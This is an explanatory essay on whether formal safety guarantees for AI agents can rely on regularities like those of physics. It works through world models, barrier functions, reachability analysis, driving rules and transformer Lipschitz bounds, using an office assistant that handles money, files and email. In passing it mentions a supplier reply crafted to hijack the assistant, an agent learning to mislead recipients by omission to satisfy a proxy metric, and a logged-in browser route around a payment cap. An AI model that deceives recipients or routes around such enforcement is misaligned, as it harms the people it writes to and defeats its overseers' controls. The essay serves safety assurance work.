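# Whether safety proofs for AI agents in software and social settings can rest on structure like that of physics

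## What a formal safety guarantee claims and assumes

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to aircraft controllers, computer chips and small operating systems. Some researchers now want to extend it to AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions, such as sending an email or running a command, and ordinary software carries them out. Proofs about aircraft, cars and robots rely on physical facts, such as that vehicles change speed gradually and that energy is conserved. An agent that handles files, payments and correspondence acts on software and people, and it is an open question whether these have any regularities that a proof could rely on in the same way. If they have none, a proof about such an agent depends entirely on somebody's description of its surroundings, and that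 description may be wrong.

Interest in proofs comes from the limits of testing. If an agent completes a thousand tasks without a disaster, its disaster rate could be zero, but it could also be one in two thousand, because an agent with that rate would still get through a thousand tasks without a disaster about 61% of the time. Confirming the very low rates that safety-critical work requires would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so an engineer testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

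Those figures also hold only if the test conditions match the conditions of use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with a million safe miles behind it. Other drivers may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, and the million miles are then weak evidence of safety. A clean record can also reduce confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out how an assessor's confidence should change with evidence when test runs may not be independent. It finds that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system should not bother testing it, because favourable results will eventually lower that confidence further.

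The starting confidence therefore has to come from something other than the tests, and so does any one-in-a-billion figure for a catastrophe that does not appear in the data. One possible source is a structural prior, a general constraint on how a system can behave that is known independently of the test data and supports conclusions about untested cases. For example, an engine's maximum thrust limits how hard it can push an aircraft on future flights as well as past ones.

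### An office assistant and four things to prove

Consider an office assistant: a language model that can read a company's files, delete them, send email and transfer money. Agents with such powers already do damage by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* concerns an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, which also destroyed a year of lecture notes. A company that wanted more than good intentions from its assistant might ask for proof of four properties:

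- The assistant never transfers more than £5,000 in a day.
- It never deletes a file on the protected list.
- It never sends private data to a stranger.
- It never misleads the recipient of an email.

A proof of the transfer cap has to deal with amounts and dates, and a proof about deletion has to deal with a list of files and the commands that remove them. Private data is harder because, although the company can define a stranger as any address outside an approved list, private information can be disclosed in different words. For example, the phrase "about twice what you earn" can reveal a salary. The last property concerns what another person comes to believe.

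Moon and Varshney (2026) make a similar distinction in *Containment Verification*. Their proofs cover properties that software can check at the point where an agent's action takes effect, such as the absence of unauthorised payments and destructive file operations. They place truthfulness and non-deception outside the method's scope.

### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues split a guarantee into a world model, a specification and a verifier. All three concern a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A policy takes the history of everything the agent has observed and done, and returns a probability for each possible next action. The office assistant's policy is learned, which means that training produced the rule and no programmer wrote it.

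A world model describes how the environment responds to actions. People may write it, or a machine may learn it from data. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states and observations. Formally, it returns a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, because the modeller sometimes has no basis for choosing a probability. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier to ask for an invoice. The supplier may send it, ignore the request, or reply with text designed to hijack the assistant. The modeller can allow all three without saying how likely each one is, and the proof then has to hold whichever happens.

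Dalrymple and colleagues favour modelling human behaviour with an overapproximation, a model that allows everything people can do and possibly more, because a model of people that was both readable and highly accurate would amount to a general AI. Some commenters on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doubt that anyone can build a useful overapproximation of human psychology.

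The difficulty is greatest in an open-ended domain, where nobody can list all the possible states, actions and consequences in advance. The assistant works in one, because anything can arrive in an inbox. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that for systems dealing directly with human users or the world economy, engineers may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand. They rank the alternatives by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the proof covers every possible world. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the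 people around it.

A specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It gives each combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the day's transfers stay within £5,000. Some specifications need a much simpler world model than others. A ban on emails to unlisted addresses concerns only the assistant's output, but proving that no recipient is misled requires a model of how emails change people's beliefs.

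An easier proxy for a hard specification may not prevent the harm the specification was meant to rule out. The company might settle for "no email contains a false statement", which a fact-checking program could at least try to enforce. But an email can also mislead by leaving things out, and an assistant trained to get results under the proxy has ample opportunity to learn to mislead that way. Under Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, a measure that tracks the real goal in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure.

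The verifier is the procedure that proves a policy meets the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word for everything from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for a person to check. They call a method "strong" only if it bounds the probability of failure or at least shows how much of the space of possibilities remains unexamined.

Validation is the separate task of checking the world model against the real environment. A verifier cannot do this because it works entirely inside the model. Smith (1985) made this argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, presented to a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. In one of Smith's examples, the American missile-warning system mistook radar echoes from the rising moon for a Soviet attack in 1960. The designers had not allowed for the moon, so a program that matched their model perfectly would have raised the same alarm.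 Smith concluded that proving every such system correct should not make people feel safer. Ladkin calls this conclusion "drastic" and traces it to the premise that mathematical verification does not address how the model relates to the real world. The premise is sound, but the conclusion is stronger than it needs to be, because programs also fail when they do not match their designers' models, and a proof removes that source of failure.

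### The guarantee as a conditional

A formal safety guarantee has the form "if the world model covers reality, the chance of a violation is at most ε". The model covers reality if it allows whatever the environment actually does in response to an action. When the verifier finds a complete proof, ε is zero. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It adds that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

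An assessor wants to know the chance of a violation with no "if" attached. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic for scientific risk estimates in general, and it carries over directly. Write V for a violation and C for the event that the model covers reality. Then

P(V) = P(V | C) × P(C) + P(V | not C) × P(not C).

The verifier bounds only P(V | C). Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

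The same thing happens with the office assistant. Suppose the verifier provides an ε of one in a billion for the transfer cap, the assessor estimates a 1% chance that the model omits some way of moving money, and such an omission would lead to a violation one time in ten. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, and reducing ε to zero would not noticeably lower it.

Ord and colleagues identify three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may be inadequate, or the calculation may contain a mistake. They take calculation errors seriously, citing a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results were flawed. A computer-checked proof deals with most calculation errors, but not with an inadequate theory or model.

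AI is shifting the balance further in that direction by making proofs easier to find. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a publicly funded British verification programme, Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which are the parts people will have to audit.

The guarantee also weakens as the agent takes more steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a policy has a complete proof and the world model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, the policy meets its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If the assistant takes 200 actions a day and q is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 98% for a single day but less than 1% for a working year of 250 days. The true probability could be far higher, since most errors in a model are harmless, but the proof doesn't establish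 that. An estimate of q made on ordinary days also will not hold against a fraudster who is looking for the steps at which the model is wrong.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, but it is less help to someone relying on a particular guarantee, because an explicit assumption can be just as false as a hidden one, and making it explicit helps only if somebody then checks it.

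They also reply that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if its world can be modelled accurately. This may well be true, but it would show only that an accurate model is possible. That model might be hidden inside the AI, and an assessor needs one that people can inspect.

### Three grounds for believing the condition

A distinction in Lee's *Modeling in Engineering and Science* helps explain what reason an assessor could have for believing that a model covers reality. A scientist tries to find a model that matches a thing, while an engineer tries to build a thing that matches a model. If Boyle's law gave the wrong pressure for a gas, the fault would lie with the law, but if a chip overheats and skips an instruction, the fault lies with the chip.

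Lee has used both styles on the same kind of problem. When programming laboratory robots in 1978, Lee controlled their timing by counting processor instructions, and the hardware was supposed to behave as specified. On a modern processor, timing depends on so many hardware details that the programmer has to study the processor and build a model of what it does. Lee remarks that most scientists and engineers use both styles, usually without knowing which one they are using.

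One reason to believe a world model is that it rests on a law tested independently of the system in question. The standard example is mechanics, which has been tested on countless other objects, many of them in experiments that could have refuted it. That evidence applies to a new aircraft before its first flight. An engineer can use such a law to construct, for example, a barrier function, a quantity that is non-negative in safe states and that the controller must keep from falling below zero. The assessor should ask who tested the law, on what other systems, and whether this system stays within the range of those tests. A confirmed observation that contradicts the law within that range is evidence against the law itself.

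A rule enforced by design is a different sort of support, because people build it rather than discover it. The daily cap holds if the company's payment service rejects any transfer that would take the total past £5,000. Moon and Varshney prove a similar result for PocketFlow, a small framework for running agents. Their proof treats the language model as a source of arbitrary actions and shows that the framework lets through only those its policy permits, so it needs no assumptions about the model's training or goals. It does assume that every outside effect passes through the framework's interface. If the assistant can also open a browser that is logged in to the bank, the cap fails, and the remedy is to close that route. Relying on such a rule therefore requires checking for ways around the enforcement.

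The remaining option is to fit a model to past data. The company might train a model on five years of correspondence and find that it predicts well how customers respond to email. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why good prediction is not enough. A model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but a safety argument often depends on what would happen if visibility changed, which is a question about causes. Installing the assistant is a similar change, because the old emails came from human colleagues and customers may read messages differently once they know that a machine writes them. A fitted model supports a guarantee only as far as there is reason, independent of the fit, to think that the new conditions resemble the old. Failure typically shows up as a drop in accuracy after deployment, when the guarantee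 is already in use.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, since people also established the laws of mechanics from data. Those laws differ in that they have been tested broadly and independently of the system being assessed.

The office assistant's transfer cap and ban on deleting protected files are well suited to enforcement by design. The privacy property can be enforced this way only in part. Software can enforce a list of approved addresses, but recognising private information in free text is usually done by another trained model. The company cannot enforce the requirement that recipients not be misled, because it does not control what its customers believe. Proving that property would need either a tested law of how people respond to messages or a model fitted to their past responses.

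The wording of a world model often doesn't show which kind of support it has. "Daily transfers do not exceed £5,000" might describe a limit in the payment service, or it might summarise five years of records in which nobody sent more. Both lead to the same proof. An assessor can tell them apart by attempting a £6,000 transfer on a test account.

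## What physical structure contributes to a proof

In proofs about vehicles and robots, conservation laws rule out some outcomes altogether. Limits on force and acceleration restrict how quickly a safe situation can become dangerous, which gives a controller time to react. Smoothness, meaning that small changes in conditions have only small effects, lets an engineer apply one test result to similar, untested conditions.

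Conservation of energy is a simple example. Suppose an unpowered trolley starts from rest at the top of a track 5 metres high. At the bottom, its energy of motion cannot exceed the energy it had from its height, so its speed cannot exceed √(2 × 9.8 × 5), or about 9.9 m/s. This holds for a track of any shape, so an engineer can choose a strong enough buffer without working out the trolley's path. The argument fails only if energy enters from elsewhere, such as a motor, a push or a strong wind. An assessor should ask for a list of every energy source, and a measured speed above 9.9 m/s would show that the list is incomplete.

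The energy limit doesn't indicate how soon the trolley will arrive, so a controller that has to react in time also needs limits on how fast things change.

### Barrier functions and limited brakes

Consider a car driving towards a stationary obstacle. Let D be the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed and b the strongest deceleration its brakes can deliver. The requirement is that D never falls below zero. D itself won't work as a barrier function, because a car 1 metre from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s still has a positive D, and no controller can save it. A better choice subtracts the distance the car needs to stop:

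h = D − v²/(2b).

If b is 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, so h is non-negative only if the obstacle is at least 50 metres away.

The next step is to show that the controller can always keep h from falling below zero. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate a, the acceleration that the controller chooses. The rate of change of h is therefore

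dh/dt = −v − (v/b) × a = −v(1 + a/b).

Under full braking, a equals −b and the rate of change of h is zero. If the controller brakes fully from the moment h reaches zero, h stays at zero until the car stops, with no distance to spare. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the general principle to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system that starts in its safe set stays there if and only if h does not decrease at any point on the set's boundary.

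Engineers now use a version that applies inside the boundary as well. At every state, there must be some input within the machine's limits for which

dh/dt ≥ −k × h,

where k is a positive constant. If the controller always picks such an input, h at time t is at least h(0) × e^(−kt), which can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. For the car, the condition works out as a ≤ b(kh/v − 1). Far from the obstacle this allows the car to speed up, and at h = 0 it demands full braking. A software filter can therefore pass on whatever a driver or planning program requests, and make the smallest possible correction when a request breaks the limit.

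The limits on a machine's inputs determine how much of the state space a proof can cover. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) points out that a machine with limited inputs may be unable to stay within the full set of acceptable states, and looks for a smaller "inner safe set" that it can stay within. Ames and colleagues describe one way to find such a set. The engineer picks an emergency manoeuvre, works out the path the machine would follow if it performed the manoeuvre from each state, and defines h as the smallest safety margin along that path. For a car whose manoeuvre is full braking, this gives exactly D − v²/(2b).

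An assessor should check that the proof uses the input limits of the real machine. For a car, the assessor can mark a line on a test track, start braking at the point where h is zero, and see whether the car stops before the line. If it doesn't, the brakes are weaker than the value b that the proof assumes. A barrier function for an agent that writes text needs a counterpart to braking, an action that reliably stops things from getting worse.

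### Reachability analysis

Finding a good barrier function by hand takes ingenuity. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, computes the safe region instead. It starts from the failure states and works backwards. It finds the states from which the system could fail in the next instant whatever the controller does, then the states that could lead to those, and so on. The result contains every state from which failure within a chosen period is unavoidable in the worst case. All other states are safe for that period, and the calculation also provides the control actions that keep the system safe.

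The analysis finds the worst case by treating everything the controller doesn't command as an opponent. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft must stay five miles apart. The controller flies one, and the analysis treats the other's pilot as an adversary who sees each of the controller's moves as it happens and responds in the most harmful way. Real pilots don't behave this way, but a controller that can avoid this adversary can avoid any other pilot flying the same aircraft.

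The opponent's powers must have a limit. Suppose a slope or a gust of wind can cancel up to 1 m/s² of the car's 4 m/s² of braking. The worst-case deceleration is then 3 m/s², and the car needs about 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 50. If the disturbance could cancel all of the braking, no distance would be enough, and every moving car would count as unsafe.

Reachability analysis can also run forwards, by collecting every state the system could enter from its present one and checking that none is a failure. In either direction, the standard method divides the possible states into a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, three variables give a million grid cells and six give a trillion. DeepReach, which Paudel and Borquez (2026) build on in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, avoids the grid by training a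 neural network to approximate the solution. This makes larger problems manageable, but someone must then show that the network never classifies an unsafe state as safe.

### Smoothness and the number of tests

A Lipschitz bound makes smoothness precise. If f is a function with Lipschitz bound L, then for any two conditions x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

Let f be a safety margin, such as the clearance left after a manoeuvre, with zero or more counting as safe. Suppose the margin measured at x is 0.5, and the margin changes by at most L = 2 per unit of distance. Within 0.25 of x, the margin can fall by at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so it is still at least zero. One test therefore shows that every condition within that distance is safe, including those nobody has tried.

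The number of tests needed depends on how many variables describe the conditions. Suppose there are d variables, each running from 0 to 1, so that the possible conditions form a unit cube. Measure the distance between two conditions by the largest difference in any one variable. If every test finds a margin of at least 0.5, each test covers the conditions within 0.25 of it, which form a smaller cube with sides of 0.5. Placing a test at every combination of 0.25 and 0.75 then covers the whole space with 2^d tests. No arrangement of tests with the same radius needs fewer, because the unit cube has 2^d corners, each at a distance of 1 from every other, and a test with a radius of 0.25 cannot cover two of them.

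The engineer needs 8 tests for three variables, 1,024 for ten, about a billion for thirty, and about 10^30 for a hundred. Smoothness therefore helps a great deal when a handful of variables describe the situation, but hardly at all when there are hundreds.

Better methods reduce these numbers without changing the pattern. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) shows how to check a barrier function on a whole region from a finite set of points, placed close together near the boundary and further apart in the interior, where the margin is larger. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Random sampling has the same problem. In *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), the error of a guarantee based on N random samples shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)), where d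 is the number of state variables. Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples with two variables and 4,096 times as many with ten.

Using earlier results to choose each test doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) considers the closely related task of finding the lowest value of an unknown Lipschitz function. A narrow dip could lie in any part of the space the search has missed, so the number of evaluations needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, and no method improves on the growth rate of a plain grid. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by counting how many small balls it takes to cover the space. Both results assume that nothing is known about the function except its Lipschitz bound. An engineer who also knows, for example, that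 only three of the hundred variables affect safety needs far fewer tests.

The bound L also needs a justification. Mechanics can provide one, because a vehicle's mass and the maximum force on it limit how sharply its motion can change. Measurements alone give only a lower bound on L, since the slope could be steeper between test points. An assessor should ask for the derivation of L and then look for pairs of measurements that contradict it. A single confirmed pair with a steeper slope invalidates every extrapolation that used the bound.

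### A safe following distance

A rule for following another car shows how physical limits combine with assumptions about people. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. One rule is never to hit another car from behind, and they calculate how large a gap the rear car must keep to obey it.

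The worst case runs as follows. The front car brakes as hard as it can. For a response time ρ, the rear car fails to react and even accelerates, and then it brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. If the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap shrinks from the moment their speeds are equal until both have stopped, so it is enough to check the gap at the start and at the end. The minimum safe gap is

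d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_rear) − v_f² / (2 × b_front),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_rear is its guaranteed braking and b_front is the front car's maximum braking.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and is certain to brake at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers about 10.4 metres during the response time, reaches 21.5 m/s, and then takes 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least about 43 metres.

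Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a journey of any length by induction. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car responds as required, and the formula ensures that the episode ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the rear car stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe again, so every new stretch of driving begins safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars following the rule in a lane do not collide, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

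The items that go into the calculation differ in what supports them:

| Item | What it rests on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Link between speed, braking and distance | Laws of motion | Centuries of independent tests cover ordinary driving |
| Response time, 0.5 s | Design of the rear car | Time the whole chain from sensor to brakes under heavy computing load |
| Rear acceleration, at most 3 m/s² | Engine or software limit | Full-throttle runs |
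| Rear braking, at least 4 m/s² | Brakes, tyres and road surface | Emergency stops on the worst surface the car may use |
| Front braking, at most 8 m/s² | Assumption about other cars and their drivers | Compare with the hardest braking recorded in traffic |
| Front car never reverses | Assumption about other drivers | Look for reversing in traffic records |

Tyre grip limits how hard the front car can brake. But RSS may use a lower figure, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the formula allows. If the front car braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop 5 metres sooner. In the worst case, a rear car that had kept the 43-metre gap would then hit it at about 6 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the figure, since it determines what each driver may assume about the others.

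An engineer who distrusts the assumption can drop it. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term of the formula would vanish and the minimum gap would rise from 43 metres to about 68. The gap would still be finite, because the rear car's speed and brakes limit how far it can travel. But if 5-metre cars kept this gap at 20 m/s, a lane would carry fewer than 1,000 cars an hour instead of about 1,500. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the larger gap because it would not allow a normal flow of traffic. In this case, then, physics alone is enough for a guarantee, and the assumption about drivers is needed to make it practical.

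Physics contributes less to a proof when danger can come from the side. A car surrounded by traffic cannot stop a neighbouring car from swerving into it, so RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident. What counts as causing one depends on rules such as "Right-of-way is given, not taken", which measuring brakes cannot confirm. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*", because it depends on what a society accepts. The paper expresses the rules in a logic of obligation and permission that it deliberately keeps independent of the equations of motion. An assessor should also keep the rules and the equations separate, because a correct equation is no evidence that drivers follow the rules.

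### Why data cannot replace a prior

An engineer knows braking limits and Lipschitz bounds before testing begins. If an action is irreversible, no amount of data about other actions can replace this knowledge.

Suppose the office assistant has worked for years in a file system that includes a command called "consolidate", which it has never used. In one possible world, A, the command merges duplicate files and saves the company money. In another, B, it permanently erases the archive. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so the assistant's record of observations and actions, H, is equally likely in both.

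A policy depends only on the record, which is the same in both worlds, so its probability p of using the command is the same too. If p is above zero, the policy risks destroying the archive in world B. A policy that is certain to be safe in both worlds must therefore set p to zero, however long the record grows, and give up the savings in world A. Bayes' rule leads to the same result:

odds of A to B after seeing H = odds before × P(H | A) / P(H | B) = odds before × 1.

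Only evidence about the command itself, such as its source code or a trial on a copy of the archive, can change the odds.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sorts the ways around it into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. Most theory of learning by trial and error makes the first assumption. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show what can happen when that assumption is false. They study agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. They prove that if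 the environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event eventually either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. An earlier work, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), similarly states that an agent either falls into a trap or fails to become optimal in this sense.

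Methods for safe exploration take the second route. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, tested theirs on terrain maps that a simulated rover had to explore. The rover starts in places known to be safe, and a Lipschitz bound limits how quickly safety can change from one place to the next. The rover enters a new place only if the measurements and the bound together indicate that it is safe, and if the rover can reach it from its safe region and return through safe places. Turchetta and colleagues state that exploring safely is impossible without any prior knowledge of what makes a place safe, for example because safety might change abruptly. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still assumes a known safe starting set and a known Lipschitz constant.

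Smoothness alone may not be enough, even with a single variable and a human mentor to consult. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that chooses between two actions and can ask a mentor which is right. They assume that advice given in one situation remains nearly right in similar ones, a form of Lipschitz condition. They then divide the range of situations into many narrow sections and let the right action vary independently between sections. Within a section the wrong action carries only a tiny risk, but these risks add up over a long run. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, a Lipschitz bound of 1 and 1,000 questions to the mentor, at least 9,000 sections receive no advice, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million steps is then at most about 0.001%,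 although the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

The same paper also shows that an agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn under standard conditions. The agent asks only in unfamiliar situations and otherwise follows its best guess. This works because the class restricts how the right action can vary, and that restriction is a form of prior knowledge.

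### Where physical models fail

The laws of mechanics are well tested, but a model of a particular machine can still be wrong, and contact between solid objects is one source of trouble. Ames and colleagues model a walking robot with ordinary equations of motion while its foot is in the air, but the model's state jumps instantly when the foot hits the ground. A barrier condition on the rate of change of h doesn't cover such a jump, so the proof must also show that every jump ends in a safe state. The Lipschitz argument fails too, because two nearly identical approaches to an edge can send a foot in quite different directions. When several impacts happen at once, the model may not even give a unique outcome, so *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) works with a set of possible outcomes. Engineers can detect contact with force sensors and accelerometers,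 and if they detect an impact while the model has the robot moving freely, the proof no longer applies.

Another weak point is the assumption that the controller knows the state exactly. Real robots estimate their position and speed from noisy sensors. Paudel and Borquez point out that when a standard safety filter acts on an estimate, the true state may already be unsafe by the time the filter intervenes. They include the estimate and its uncertainty in the reachability calculation and treat surprising measurements as moves by an opponent of limited strength. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with the standard filter. However, their guarantee covers each moment separately, not a whole journey. A robot that is safe with probability 99% at each of 100 moments could, in the worst case, be certain to fail at one of them. Engineers can check the assumed limit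 on surprising measurements by comparing each measurement with the estimator's prediction. A difference larger than the limit means that the calculation has underestimated the uncertainty.

A disturbance bound can be too small even if every law in the model is correct. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024), the disturbance stands for everything the model leaves out, so its bound is a claim about how large the effect of those omissions can be. The car in the earlier example needed 67 metres to stop because a disturbance could cancel 1 m/s² of its braking. If the true disturbance is 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres and hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s.

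Some barrier functions protect against small errors of this kind. Ames and colleagues note that if the barrier condition also holds outside the safe set, where h is negative, it forces h to rise and brings the system back. The car lacks this protection because, once h is negative, raising it would take stronger braking than the car has. The bound must therefore be right in advance, and engineers test it by recording the difference between the predicted and the measured acceleration. One reliable reading above the bound refutes it, but a long record of smaller readings supports it only for the weather, roads and loads in which they were taken.

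*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) applies the idea of a bounded disturbance to a language model that supervises a physical system. The model adjusts goals and settings every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the system stable. Du and Chan treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance and assume that it rarely exceeds a certain size. If that is true and the fast controller can tolerate disturbances of that size, the whole system stays close to its intended behaviour. They describe this as "a design template, not a theorem". Engineers can measure how large gusts and slopes get, but mechanics sets no limit on the size of a language model's mistakes.

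Finally, machines wear out and road surfaces change. If the brakes in the RSS example deteriorate from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows from 43 to about 62 metres, and a car that still keeps 43 metres no longer has a guarantee. Worn brakes can still slow a car gently, so everyday driving may not reveal the loss, and engineers need periodic full-force tests.

A controller can also update its model while it runs. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) makes the safe region depend on quantities that may change, so a new estimate gives a new region. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulate a car that must stay in its lane on wet or icy roads, where the tyres can reach the limit of their grip. Their controller keeps updating its friction estimate and adjusts its safety condition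 to match. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how well the estimates represent the real uncertainty about the road.

Engineers can also turn the proof's assumptions into automatic checks. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model of RSS, measures how well the simulated cars agree with the model, and reports counterexamples to the model's maintainers. A monitor helps on the road only if it raises the alarm while the car still has room to stop.

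## Checking the policy for smoothness and other regularities

For a car, a Lipschitz bound lets an engineer apply one test result to nearby, untested conditions. If a language model had a small enough bound, its response to one email would be evidence about its response to similar emails. Whether a model has such a bound depends on how it is built.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the self-attention part of a layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average computed from the tokens' vectors. The weights depend on how well pairs of vectors match. The model measures each match by multiplying the two vectors together, and exponentiates the result before averaging.

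Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this standard design has no global Lipschitz bound. A version with one number per token shows why. Suppose three tokens have the values x, s and −s, and the first token gives each value y a weight proportional to e^(xy). At x = 0 the weights are equal, so the first token's output is the plain average, which is zero. Increasing x slightly shifts weight from −s to s, which changes the output more when those values are further apart. The output's rate of change at x = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10, and 6,667 when s is 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single number limits the rate everywhere.

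Attention does have a Lipschitz bound on any bounded set of inputs, and real inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) regards the restriction to bounded inputs as unimportant in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. But every function on a finite set has a Lipschitz bound, however erratic the function is, so the bound's usefulness in a proof depends on its size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the vectors.

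Researchers can also change the design, as Kim and colleagues did when they replaced the multiplication with a measure of distance between vectors. They proved a bound for the new design that holds for all inputs and, with one way of measuring changes, grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. But this bound covers a single attention layer, and bounds multiply when layers are stacked, so twelve layers with a bound of 2 each have a combined bound of 2^12, or 4,096.

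### The price of an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a Lipschitz bound on whole transformers throughout training. They changed the attention formula, removed components that have no such bound, and limited the size of the weight matrices after every training step. They calculated the bound for the complete network from the bounds of its parts.

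The largest models Newhouse and colleagues trained had 145 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run today's agents. The comparison model, which had no bound, predicted the next token of internet text correctly 39.4% of the time. A model with a bound of 10 was correct 21.2% of the time. Another, trained on the same amount of text as the comparison model, reached 36.5% with a bound of 10^110. To match the comparison model, the researchers had to let the bound rise to 10^264 and train on four times as much text.

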